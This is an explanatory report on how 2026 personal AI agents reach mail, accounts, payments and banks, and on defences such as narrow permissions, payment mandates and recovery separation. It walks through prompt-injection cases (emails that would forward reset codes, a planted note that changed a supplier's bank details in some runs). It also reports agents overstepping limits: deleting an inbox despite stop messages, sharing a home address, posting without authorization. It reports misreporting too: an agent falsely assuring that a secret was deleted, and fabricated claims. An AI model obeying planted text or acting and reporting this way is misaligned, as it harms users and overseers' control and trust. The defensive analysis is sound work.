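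Büttner and Gruschka scored each account by the easiest way into it. An account with a physical security key, which they rated high, still scores low if its recovery email address is rated low. Most of the Google accounts scored low for this reason. This result is a worst case, because Büttner and Gruschka couldn't inspect the recovery mailboxes and so rated them all low. They also cite a 2023 study by Amft and colleagues, who tested account recovery at 71 websites and found many insecure procedures, some of which let them bypass the second login step.

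Their lockout score estimates how many things a user must lose before losing the account. In their example, a user can get in with a phone alone, or with a tablet and a remembered password. That scores 2, because the user can still get in after losing any one of these. Ten of the Google accounts and 17 of the Apple accounts scored 1, and in all but one of these the critical item was the phone. Several authentication factors may therefore be on one device. An agent that controls the phone could hold all of them, although the user would still regard the account as having two-step protection.

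### Links that carry too much permission

People also connect accounts on purpose, so that an event in one triggers an action in another. Researchers measured the excess permissions these links had years before AI agents used them. Earlence Fernandes, a co-author of the 2025 paper on agentic computing discussed earlier, led two of the first studies.

In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016), Fernandes, Jung and Prakash examined the source code of 499 apps for SmartThings, Samsung's system for controlling locks, lights and alarms. They compared what each app could do with what its code did. About 55% had more access than they used because the platform's permissions were too broad. For example, an app that only needed to lock a door could also unlock it. The platform also gave an app full access to any device the user connected to it, so 42% received whole groups of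 permissions they had neither requested nor used. Most of this excess came from the platform's design, and more careful developers could not have avoided it.

*Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2018) examines platforms that let users automate their accounts and devices. On the best known, IFTTT ("If This Then That"), a user can write a rule such as "if the smoke alarm sounds, turn off the oven". The platform stores OAuth tokens for every service its users connect, and the researchers found that many tokens allowed far more than any rule needed. An attacker who broke into the platform could have misused the accounts and devices of a very large number of people.

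They built an alternative that gave each rule its own narrow token without asking the user for more approvals. It added less than 15 milliseconds to the time each rule took to run and reduced the number of rules the system could handle by 2.5%. So narrow permissions need not be slow or tiresome, but this method works because the user writes each rule in advance, which the user of a general-purpose agent does not do.

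### Agents that handle email

The programmer Simon Willison warned in June 2025 about a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent with full access to a mailbox has all three, since anyone can put text in front of it by sending an email. In Willison's example, a stranger's message asks the assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails and then delete them from the inbox. The forwarded emails would let the stranger into the user's other accounts, and deleting the originals would make this harder for the user to notice.

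The software developer Martin Fowler discussed the same worry in *Agentic Email* (February 2026), after hearing that some "very senior and powerful people" had given agents access to their mail. At the time, he knew of no major breach caused by such an agent, but he thought attackers might not have tried hard yet.

A test with a different target suggests how a single email can affect records elsewhere. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a team of agents that processed supplier invoices. One email contained a genuine invoice and a planted note asking any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank details. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those the agent changed the account. No payment was misdirected during the test, but after the change the next one would have gone to the wrong account. The researchers then replaced one agent with a narrow tool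 between the mailbox and the other agents. In another 40 runs, no part of the note got past the tool and no account changed. The test used only one malicious email, so it can't show how the tool would handle others.

Newer models may also be much harder to fool. Willison (2026) discusses an evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, in which all 720 prompt injection attempts against three Anthropic models failed. The models were running as coding agents with an extra safety check, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He still objects that an attacker can keep trying, so a defence that works 99% of the time will eventually fail. He prefers to remove one part of the trifecta, and thinks the easiest is the ability to send information out. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, for instance, limits outgoing network requests.

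#### Keeping recovery out of the agent's reach

Fowler describes a stricter arrangement used by someone he talked to. The agent can read mail but can't send it or connect to the internet. It writes proposed replies to a plain-text file, where nobody can hide instructions in the formatting, and the user decides what to send. Fowler accepts that these limits make the agent far less capable.

Read-only access would not be enough without the block on internet connections. A read-only agent can still see a reset code, and if it also has a web browser, it could enter the code at the service that sent it. With both restrictions, the agent can see the code but cannot use it or pass it on.

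The drafts also help only if the user reads them properly. In an Anthropic study that Willison reports, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the approval prompts of a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. A strange letter is probably easier to spot than a strange command, but someone who approves fifty drafts a day may stop reading them.

Passkeys reduce the need for codes. A passkey is a cryptographic key that the user unlocks on their own device, typically with a fingerprint or PIN, so logging in sends no code to the mailbox for an agent to read. Google began supporting passkeys in 2023, and by May 2024 people had set them up on more than 400 million Google accounts. The benefit disappears if the service will still reset the account by email, because an agent that controls the mailbox can use the reset instead.

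The user can also move recovery to a mailbox or phone number that the agent can't read. Büttner and Gruschka observed that Facebook enforced a similar separation by not allowing the same phone number for login codes and recovery, whereas LinkedIn automatically used a new number for both. A separate channel helps only while the user can still get into it, and a rarely used mailbox is easy to forget.

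Giving a backup to another person or company reduces that danger but also gives them power over the account. *SoK* (2026), a review of recovery methods for cryptocurrency and other financial accounts, found that additional helpers and backups often prevented permanent loss but made coercion, collusion or theft possible. Only 8 entries in its comparison mentioned coercion when describing the adversary, while 22 mentioned collusion. The review treats the 8 as a minimum because researchers rarely model coercion formally.

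*SoK* also found that many studies explain how to regain access but not what to do next, such as replacing keys or removing old helpers. For someone recovering an account from a hijacked agent, those steps matter as much as the new password, because the intruder may still have a way back in until the user checks the recovery settings and revokes the agent's tokens.

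## How much access do today's personal agents hold?

Personal agents became mass-market products in 2026. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September, and people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by mid-November, according to Paul's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). OpenAI has released "always on" helpers called dots, and xAI released a test version of Grok Bot in August. Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, a free open-source agent that people install themselves, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*. Apple and Google are building agents into products that already hold much of their users' data.

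### What the main products can reach

Muse can connect to a user's email, calendar, payments, health services, shopping accounts and smart home. Before the launch, Android Authority reported that it might also connect to users' cars. Each user's Muse runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud. The virtual machine stores the user's data and the credentials for connected services. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app.

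Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says users choose whether Muse may only read their mail or also send it. Muse checks with them before "sensitive actions" such as sending an email or making a purchase, and it keeps a record of what it has done. A separate program called Sentinel inspects everything Muse tries to send to the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorizes each action, and Meta says Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed.

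Meta also lets Muse log in to websites with stored passwords that it can't see, so a planted instruction can't make it reveal them. But a hijacker who controls an agent that is already logged in has little need for the password.

ChatGPT can read from and write to Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, Dropbox and other services, according to OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026). On a Mac, the available apps may include Apple Messages, according to *ChatGPT*, Cedarville University's page for its students and staff. The help pages in OpenAI's *ChatGPT* also cover connecting U.S. financial accounts, managing health information and letting ChatGPT use websites where the user signs in. Users can also connect apps to a dot. Dots, like Muse, run on dedicated cloud computers, according to the Associated Press report *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*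 (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

Grok Bot can use connected apps, websites, a cloud computer and apps on the user's phone. With permission, it can also run commands on the user's own Mac or Windows computer. A user can have several Bots, but xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* warns against treating them as separate for security. All of a user's Bots share one cloud computer, including its files and logged-in browser sessions, so setting up one Bot for shopping and another for work mail doesn't keep their access separate.

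OpenClaw runs on a computer that its owner provides, and the owner can message it through ordinary chat apps. It can read files, run commands and control a browser, and the owner decides which of these need approval.

In June 2026, Apple showed an upgraded Siri that can act across apps. This requires deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years, according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*. Users of the new version, Siri AI, can also switch on ChatGPT as an extension, according to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*.

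Google launched Gemini Agent in November 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive plan. It could use Gmail, Calendar and the web, and it asked for confirmation before buying anything or sending a message.

| Agent and date of the information | What it can reach | Where it runs | What it may do without asking | What a standing permission covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (September–October 2026) | Mail, calendar, payments, health, shopping, smart home | Meta's cloud, with apps on the user's devices | Actions that Meta doesn't treat as sensitive | In one case, accepting offers and giving out a home address |
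| ChatGPT apps and dots (August–November 2026) | Mail, calendar, files, work chat, health and U.S. financial data | OpenAI's cloud; ChatGPT can also operate a Mac | Read connected apps, if the user selects "Allow read actions" in ChatGPT | Reading, but not making changes |
| Grok Bot (23 November 2026) | Connected apps, websites, phone apps and, with permission, the user's computer | One cloud computer for all of a user's Bots | Most actions, unless an automated review stops them | Actions similar to the one the user approved |
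| OpenClaw (early 2026) | Whatever the owner connects, including files, mail and, through add-ons, some cars | The owner's computer or a rented server | Whatever the owner's settings allow | Commands the owner has added to an approved list |
| Siri AI (June 2026 and later) | Personal data and actions in many apps | Apple devices and Apple's cloud | Varies by action; an app's developer can require confirmation | Use of an extension such as ChatGPT, once switched on |
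| Gemini Agent (November 2025) | Gmail, Calendar, other Google services and websites | Google's cloud | Research and preparation | Use of connected Google services until the user disconnects them |

Most of these entries are based on the makers' own descriptions, so they show what each company intends rather than how reliably its controls work. The Google entry is a year old and may understate what Google's agents can do now.

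The companies differ in which actions need approval. Meta lists the kinds of action that do, whereas xAI lets most actions run and uses a model to pick out the exceptions. ChatGPT's setting separates reading from writing. This is easy to understand, but it leaves the agent free to collect private information, and revoking access later doesn't erase what it has collected.

### Three routes to access

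An agent can reach an account through a connector, by operating a browser or screen as a person would, or through a permission from the operating system. The same agent may use all three.

Connectors use the OAuth grants and scopes described earlier. For example, according to Meta's instructions for connecting outside agents to its services, the user signs in and selects apps on a consent screen. They can later change each app's scope to "Read" or "Manage" in their Facebook settings.

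An agent may have its own approval settings on top of such a grant. In ChatGPT, "Always ask" means that the model waits for approval before reading an app's information or changing anything. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, these settings don't alter the access that the outside service has granted. A user who selects "Always ask" may still have given ChatGPT a token that can send mail, and would have to change the grant itself to remove that access.

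Connectors can also bring in text that the user didn't request at that moment. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* gives the example of a conversation that receives new messages from a Slack channel the user has asked ChatGPT to monitor. This helps an agent respond quickly, but it also lets anyone who can post in the channel send text to the agent.

An agent with a browser doesn't need a connector, because it can log in to a website and click the same buttons as the user. Most websites have no read-only login, so an agent that only needs to check a delivery date can usually change the delivery address too. Users can see Muse's browser, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), but few will watch an agent they use to save time.

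If a website asks for a passkey or for approval on another device, Grok Bot gives the user control of its cloud computer until they complete the step, so the agent doesn't get the passkey. The agent then continues in the logged-in session, which stays open until someone signs out or it expires, even if the user deletes the Bot.

Other agents operate the user's own computer. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT needs two permissions to do this on a Mac: Screen Recording, which lets it see the display, and Accessibility, which lets it control other apps. Both extend well beyond a single account, so an agent looking up a recipe might also see a message that appears in the corner of the screen.

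An operating-system permission can expose data from many apps even when nothing is on the screen. Full Disk Access on a Mac lets a program read other programs' files, including stored mail and messages. Notification access on Android lets a program read other apps' alerts. Recent versions of Android hide many login codes from these programs, which reduces the risk to account recovery. Alerts can still contain parts of private conversations.

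Such permissions let an agent get around an account provider's limits. The messaging service Signal encrypts messages so that only the devices in a conversation can read them. An agent on one of those devices can read any message the device decrypts and displays, and Signal may not know the agent is there.

### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, tried giving an agent control of a whole phone in December 2025. It built its Doubao assistant into a preview model of the Nubia M153, a phone made by ZTE. If a user asked Doubao for the lowest price on a product, it could open several shopping apps in turn, read the screen and tap through the menus. The assistant relied on a system-level permission that Android reserves for software approved by the phone's maker.

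Other companies' apps soon began to interfere with the assistant. Some users reported that WeChat, which many people in China use for messages and payments, had logged them out or warned them about unusual activity. The shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay also obstructed the assistant. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no special action and that the phone might have triggered its existing security checks.

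ByteDance replied that the assistant acted only with the user's authorization and left sensitive steps such as payment to the user, but the company switched off the assistant's control of WeChat. On 5 December it announced further limits on the assistant's use of banking and payment apps, some games, and apps where automated activity could earn rewards.

The app companies had a plausible security reason to object, because rapid automated taps are also a sign of fraud. They also had commercial reasons, because an assistant that picks the cheapest product ignores the advertisements and recommendations that help pay for a shopping app. The public statements don't show how much each reason mattered.

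The case shows that account providers can limit an agent even after the user and the phone's maker have both agreed to give it access. Amazon has also refused to let Muse shop on its site, and some banks have restricted agents. But this protection depends on the provider detecting the agent, and a crude response can lock users out of their own accounts, at least for a while, as when WeChat logs someone out because of their assistant.

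### The scope of "always allow"

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, tried Muse in late September 2026 by asking it to sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips reports that Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer Robb's home address without his knowledge. Within a day, the buyer arrived outside his house late at night, and Muse sent an automated "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, also without his knowledge.

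Meta began investigating, and it was unclear at first whether Muse had exceeded its permissions (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). Robb later learned it had not. He had selected "always allow" when he first let Muse use his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address.

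The permission therefore worked as Meta had built it, but it covered too much. Robb had made a decision about an app before there was any buyer, and Muse later treated it as permission to decide who could know where he lived. Meta's examples of sensitive actions were sending an email and making a purchase, but telling a stranger someone's address can be more dangerous than either.

For another item, Muse seemingly suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the mistake. A narrower permission would have kept the address private, but it wouldn't have prevented the pricing error, because Muse needed to negotiate to do its job. The remedy for that error would be a fixed minimum enforced by software outside the model.

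Nobody coerced Robb, and he and the buyer made amends. He has said he would consider using Muse again. Still, the incident shows that an agent can expose its user to physical risk with permission to read a profile and permission to answer buyers, even though each seems harmless separately.

According to Grok Bot's documentation, when a user chooses "always allow", the Bot carries out the proposed action and saves a rule so that "similar actions run on their own". A user can have 20 such rules. After that, each new "always allow" replaces the oldest. Users can also write rules that make the Bot ask first, and these take priority if the two conflict. An automated review can still stop an action that a saved rule would allow.

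This arrangement is more cautious than a single switch for a whole app, but it still relies on a model to classify which actions are similar, and xAI advises users not to rely on the review alone. The company recommends a short, narrow rule for each action and warns against broad rules such as "allow everything in the browser". Narrow rules are safer but more tiresome, because the user has to answer more prompts.

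If the Bot asks for approval during background work and the user doesn't reply, the request sensibly expires after 30 minutes and the action doesn't happen. Emails that the Bot writes in response to an incoming message wait as drafts, at least when it uses its own address. The automated review doesn't treat text from emails and web pages as a request from the user, which is meant to stop planted instructions from authorizing anything. But users can turn the whole review off, and the Bot then acts without any of these checks.

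### Did Muse read messages without permission?

In late September Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, although he hadn't given it that access. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the integration was "entirely opt-in" and that a user would have to turn on both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector inside Muse. Aten said he had granted neither.

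In *Muse privacy and trust*, software developer Manton Reece (2026) describes testing part of Meta's defence on his own computer. He added test code to a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside Apple's sandbox (a set of restrictions on what an app can access). The code tried to read the Messages database, but macOS blocked it because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. He then tried an indirect route through another program, but the system displayed a prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed.

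Reece's test makes it unlikely that Muse secretly read the database, but it doesn't show what happened on Aten's Mac, where some permission may have been on without his realizing it. Muse had told Aten that it read his notifications, and Reece concluded that Muse had made this up. Users who want to know what an agent has accessed therefore need a record kept by the operating system or the service.

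Inside Meta, an employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, and called this "an extreme privacy violation". A colleague found that Muse had permission to read notifications on Android phones by default, according to *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026), a summary of a Reuters investigation. Meta's spokesperson answered that Android users must opt in to notification access, and that employees test different versions from the public one. The colleague and the spokesperson could both be right if the default applied only to a staff version, but this isn't clear from the published accounts.

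Other alarming messages turned out to be false. During a conversation about fishing, Muse gave one employee balances for two financial accounts, down to the cent. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team said the agent appeared to be making such things up because built-in prompts encouraged it to engage users between sessions. He wrote that the inventions tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics", including money and security.

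An invented account balance reveals no private data, but someone who knows that an agent can read their messages may believe a false claim that it has found something damaging. If agents often make things up, users may also dismiss a true warning that someone has misused their account.

### Who should decide what an agent can read?

Since 2019, macOS has blocked apps from reading many kinds of files without the user's consent, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. Full Disk Access is a very broad form of this consent. Apple introduced it long before personal agents were common, and it suits backup programs, which have to copy everything.

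On 2 October 2026 Apple warned developers that agents were gaining access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". It said the risks would grow substantially as agents became more capable, and announced stricter controls, but named no company. *Apple wants to stop you from blindly trusting AI agents* (Pandey, 2026) reported the plan the next day. Details of macOS 27.3 followed in November. It adds app-by-app permissions for agents and stronger warnings before a user grants Full Disk Access, according to *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access* (Pandey, 2026).

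App-by-app permission should help users who want an agent to read their mail but not their messages. It still grants much more access than most tasks require, and it wouldn't limit what an agent can do through a cloud connector. An agent that can't open the Mac's mail files could still read the same mailbox through a Gmail connector.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, has called for operating systems to let developers opt their apps out of access by agents. She argues that encryption can protect a message on its way between two phones, but not from an agent with permission to read everything on one of them. Both people in a conversation are exposed even if only one of them uses the agent. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech similarly told the Associated Press that an agent that reads someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to it.

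In May 2025, Signal introduced something like an opt-out by using a Windows feature meant for copyrighted video to stop Microsoft's Recall, which takes regular screenshots, from capturing Signal conversations. Signal acknowledged that this could interfere with screen readers and other accessibility tools. A purpose-built opt-out could exempt them, but the operating system would then need a reliable way to distinguish a screen reader from an agent.

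The agents' makers reply that access is voluntary and that people want the help it makes possible. An agent can't find a double booking without seeing the calendar. Meta points out that users choose which apps Muse connects to and can disconnect them at any time. Rivera was worried about privacy but also described agents as "unprecedentedly useful". A blanket opt-out would override users who understand the risks and still want the help. It could also let a shop or bank block a rival's agent for commercial reasons while claiming to do it for safety.

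Platform owners have a similar conflict of interest. Apple is restricting other companies' agents while giving Siri deep access to the same kinds of data, and Google controls both Android and Gemini. Because of this concern, the European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses.

Apple's warning is still reasonable despite that concern, because Robb misunderstood a permission he himself had granted, and a broad file permission would be even easier to misunderstand. But a rule that restricts only outside agents would leave the platform's own assistant with the most access on the device. To limit leverage, the same limits and records should apply to both outside agents and the platform's assistant.

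### When an agent doesn't stop

These permissions matter less if the user can stop an agent as soon as something goes wrong. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety and alignment director at Meta Superintelligence, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had deleted her inbox, even though she had told it to confirm with her before acting. TechCrunch covered the incident the following month in *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents*.

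By her own account, Yue had tested the agent for weeks on a small practice inbox, where it behaved well. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent reached the limit on how much text its model could handle at once. It replaced the earlier conversation with a summary that left out her instruction to wait. When it began deleting mail, she sent several messages telling it to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to her Mac mini to end the process. She called it a rookie mistake.

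Yue's instruction limiting the agent was part of the conversation, and the agent lost it along with the rest. Nothing suggests that it deliberately defied her. The mail permission that let it tidy the inbox also let it delete messages. If the mail service had required her approval for deletions, the safeguard would not have depended on the agent's memory.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases of related failures from a planned test. The researchers gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat service, lasting memory, file storage and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

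In one case, someone other than the agent's owner emailed it a secret and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it disabled its own mail set-up, leaving its owner without a working tool. It then assured the other person that the secret was gone, although the email was still on the provider's server.

Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but revealed the number when asked for the whole message. In a third case, an agent recognized that a researcher was impersonating its owner. When the researcher tried again in a new chat channel, where the earlier attempt wasn't visible, the agent accepted the false identity and deleted its own files.

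These cases show several ways an agent can accidentally harm its owner, and some of them, such as revealing private mail to a stranger, would also help an extortionist. But the researchers were looking for failures and didn't measure how often each one happened. They also used early-2026 models with generous permissions, so the results don't show how often a current commercial agent would fail.

An agent can also do damage through people who have more access than it does. At Meta, an engineer asked an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without authorization. The colleague followed the flawed advice and accidentally exposed company and user-related data to engineers who weren't authorized to see it. According to TechCrunch, the exposure lasted two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Limiting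 the agent's access to the data would not have prevented this, because the colleague exposed it using their own access.

There is little systematic information on how well users can stop commercial agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 widely used agents, mostly from public documents. It found four that could work autonomously but had no documented way to stop an individual run. For 25 of the 30, it found no published results from the developer's own safety tests. Missing documentation doesn't prove that a control or a test is missing, but an undocumented control may be hard for a user to find in a hurry.

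Even a working stop button may come too late, because halting an agent does not recall a message it has sent or restore a file it has permanently deleted. xAI notes that its approval controls do not reverse completed work either. A stop command sent through the chat is the least reliable kind, because it works only if the model reads and follows it. Ending the program from outside, as Yue did, avoids that problem when the agent runs on a computer within reach. With a cloud agent, the user has to rely on the company's stop control or revoke the agent's access at each connected service.

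## What can an agent do with a person's money?

A stop button doesn't reverse a payment that has already gone out, so the limits that apply before an agent pays are especially important. Those limits depend on how the agent gets access to the money.

| Kind of access | What it permits | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transactions | Seeing balances, payees and amounts, but not moving money | The bank, or the user by withdrawing consent |
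| Paying with a stored card | Any purchase that the shop and the card issuer accept | The shop, the card issuer, or the user by freezing the card |
| Using a payment credential made for agents | Purchases within stated limits, such as one shop and a maximum price | Whoever checks the credential, such as a digital wallet or the shop |
| Operating the bank's website | Most of what the customer can do there, often including transfers and changes to contact details | The bank, if it detects the agent |

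An agent using a stored card may never see the card number, but that hardly limits what it can spend. If it uses a card with a $5,000 limit to buy a $30 book, the user is relying on the agent, or on an approval prompt, to prevent other purchases.

### How signed mandates limit a purchase

An ordinary OAuth scope can't specify an amount, so payment companies have designed separate credentials for agents. Google announced one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is now taking over its development, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

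AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. It therefore treats every AI model in a purchase, including the user's own agent, as a potential attacker and relies on checks outside the models.

The agent gets its permission from mandates, which are digitally signed records of what it may do. A checkout mandate covers the goods and the shop, and a payment mandate covers the money. Either can be "open", setting limits for an order the agent hasn't assembled yet, or "closed", describing one finished order. Some explanations, such as one by PayPal, use the older names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

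AP2's documentation uses the purchase of a pair of gold trainers as an example. The mandate shown in *Payment Mandate* allows a payment of up to $200, only to a shop called Demo Merchant, and expires after an hour. The matching checkout mandate allows one pair of a particular shoe in a women's size 9. *Flow Examples* describes what happens if the user then leaves the agent to complete the purchase.

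1. The agent drafts the two open mandates with these limits.
2. A screen run by ordinary software, with no AI model involved, shows the limits to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or something similar. The software signs the mandates and ties them to the agent's own cryptographic key, so that nobody else can use them.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed description of the order. The price is $199.
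4. The agent signs closed mandates for this order and links them to the open ones.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the user's card, compares the payment with the user's limits. If it fits, the provider issues a token for this payment.
6. The shop compares the order with the limits on goods and shops. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
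7. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all of these checks to run in ordinary code, so a hijacker can't get past them by fooling a model. The table shows what should happen if a hijacked agent changes the order.

| Attempted order | Limit it breaks | Who should reject it |
|---|---|---|
| The same shoes for $250 | $200 maximum | Credential provider |
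| A payment to another shop | Named merchant | Credential provider |
| Different shoes from Demo Merchant for $199 | Permitted item | Shop |
| The same order two hours later | One-hour expiry | Credential provider and shop |
| A second pair under the same mandates | Ban on reusing them | The agent itself; payment companies may also reject it |

The last row is the weakest. The protocol makes the agent itself responsible for not signing a second order. Payment companies may check for one but don't have to. The documentation suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before it is signed, but doesn't require this. If a hijacked agent signed twice and nobody else checked, the user could pay $398 despite a $200 limit. For repeated purchases, a user can set a total budget and a maximum number of payments, but somebody then has to keep a running count.

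The signature in step 2 also doesn't have to be the user's. AP2 lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key after the user approves, and the published example appears to use such a key. This still limits what a hijacked model can do, but it gives the user less protection against the company itself.

Other safeguards are only recommendations, as with OAuth. Mandates should expire as soon as the task allows, and the agent's app should let users manage the active ones. No mandate can ensure that the agent chooses well. If a seller's planted text persuades the agent to buy poor shoes that match the description, the purchase still passes every check.

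### Tokens from Stripe and the card networks

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed a rival system, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which uses a shared payment token. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time, and never reveals the card number. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a limit of $10 and lasts 24 hours. To buy the trainers, the agent would create a token for Demo Merchant with a maximum of $199, because Stripe expects the limit to match the order total.

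AP2 and shared payment tokens can both restrict a payment's merchant, amount and expiry. In AP2 the user approves these limits on a separate screen before the agent shops, whereas the agent sets the limits on a shared payment token. A dishonest shop that receives the token can't charge more than the limit or pass the token to another seller. Protection against a hijacked agent depends on whether the agent's company enforces the user's wishes in code that the model can't influence. The agent can revoke the token at any time, but this helps less if the agent is the one misusing it.

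Visa and Mastercard have tokens that cover more shops. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* quotes a Stripe executive who says these are "scoped to the customer's intent" and that an agent can use them with any seller that accepts agentic payments. This suits an agent comparing prices at ten shops, but without a named merchant, the limits on its spending depend more on the amount and the description of the user's intent. Mastercard wants the token to represent the customer's chosen card so that the customer keeps the card's rewards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

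Stripe supports its token within the Universal Commerce Protocol, the shopping standard that AP2 is also designed to work with. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that Affirm and Klarna, which let shoppers pay in instalments, have adopted the token too. An agent may therefore be able to take on debt for its user as well as spend their money.

Few people let AI agents shop for them yet. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected the number to double within months, according to *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026). But Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said agent purchases would remain "very small" beside the rest of its business over the next four quarters (Hobart-Williams, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, 2026). In July, Mastercard cited an estimate that agents handle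 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value. If that's right, the average agent purchase is about half the size of the average online purchase, so people seem to be trusting agents with smaller sums first.

Visa expects companies' automatic invoice payments to be among the first uses to catch on. The seL4 test described earlier involved similar work, and in it a planted note changed a supplier's bank details. A limit on the amount wouldn't have helped, because the amount was correct and the payee was wrong.

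### Why US banks restricted agents

These credentials don't help if the agent logs in to the user's bank. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that large US banks had found outside agents in customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent their login details, which breaks most banks' rules. Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. JPMorgan's measures included blocking some services that share customers' credentials, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

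The banks feared what an agent might do with a login that can move money. Some had seen agents phone call centres or take steps that appeared to go beyond the customer's instructions. Many banks can't reliably tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, and one executive said it was hard to distinguish an authorized agent from one that had got in without permission.

It isn't clear how much harm agents have done. Mills relied largely on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". EconoTimes noted that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the reported detections. TechRadar's opinion piece *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* warned about agents but acknowledged that there was no confirmed epidemic of them emptying savings accounts. Banks also can't know what customers told their agents, so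 customers may have requested some of the actions that appeared independent.

Some bank executives doubt that a full ban would last, because customers will want to use agents. Most banks have allowed agents read-only access or are moving towards it, and they already allow it for budgeting programs such as Quicken. A ban could also make agents harder to detect, because an agent with approved access can identify itself, while one that the bank would block has to pass as a person to get in. Banks also have a commercial interest in restricting agents, since an agent that moved idle savings to whichever bank paid the highest rate would cost some of them money.

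Read-only access seems a sensible compromise for preventing theft. While banks can't tell agents apart, there is a strong case for blocking password-based access, because the same password usually allows someone to do everything from checking the balance to transferring money.

### Who bears the loss?

In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. If a thief uses a stolen password, the customer normally loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if they take longer. If they don't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it, they can also lose whatever the thief takes after that.

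A transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, such as a password, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to make transfers. The rule's official commentary says that if a relative or co-worker with access goes beyond what the customer agreed to, the customer is fully liable until they notify the bank.

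Suppose a user gives an agent their bank password and asks it to pay an $80 electricity bill, and the agent sends $800. By analogy with the co-worker, the user bears the loss as far as the bank is concerned, though they might have a claim against the agent's company, depending on its terms. Deleting the agent wouldn't count as notice to the bank, so a user who has lost trust in the agent should change the password and tell the bank.

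But the analogy isn't perfect, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so software can't be the person who received the password. The company behind the agent could count as that person, but it may say it only stored the password for the user's own use. If the agent runs on the user's computer, there may be no company involved.

Liability is even harder to determine when an attacker hijacks the agent. Guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, treats a transfer as unauthorized if a fraudster tricked the customer into revealing their login and then used it. In a prompt injection attack, the user's own agent makes the transfer with credentials it holds legitimately, but on instructions from someone the user never authorized, and the fraudster never gets the login. The text of the rule doesn't settle whether the bank or the customer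 should bear that loss. A bank can't settle it through its terms of service, because the law doesn't let customers waive these protections, and customers' carelessness alone doesn't raise the caps on their liability.

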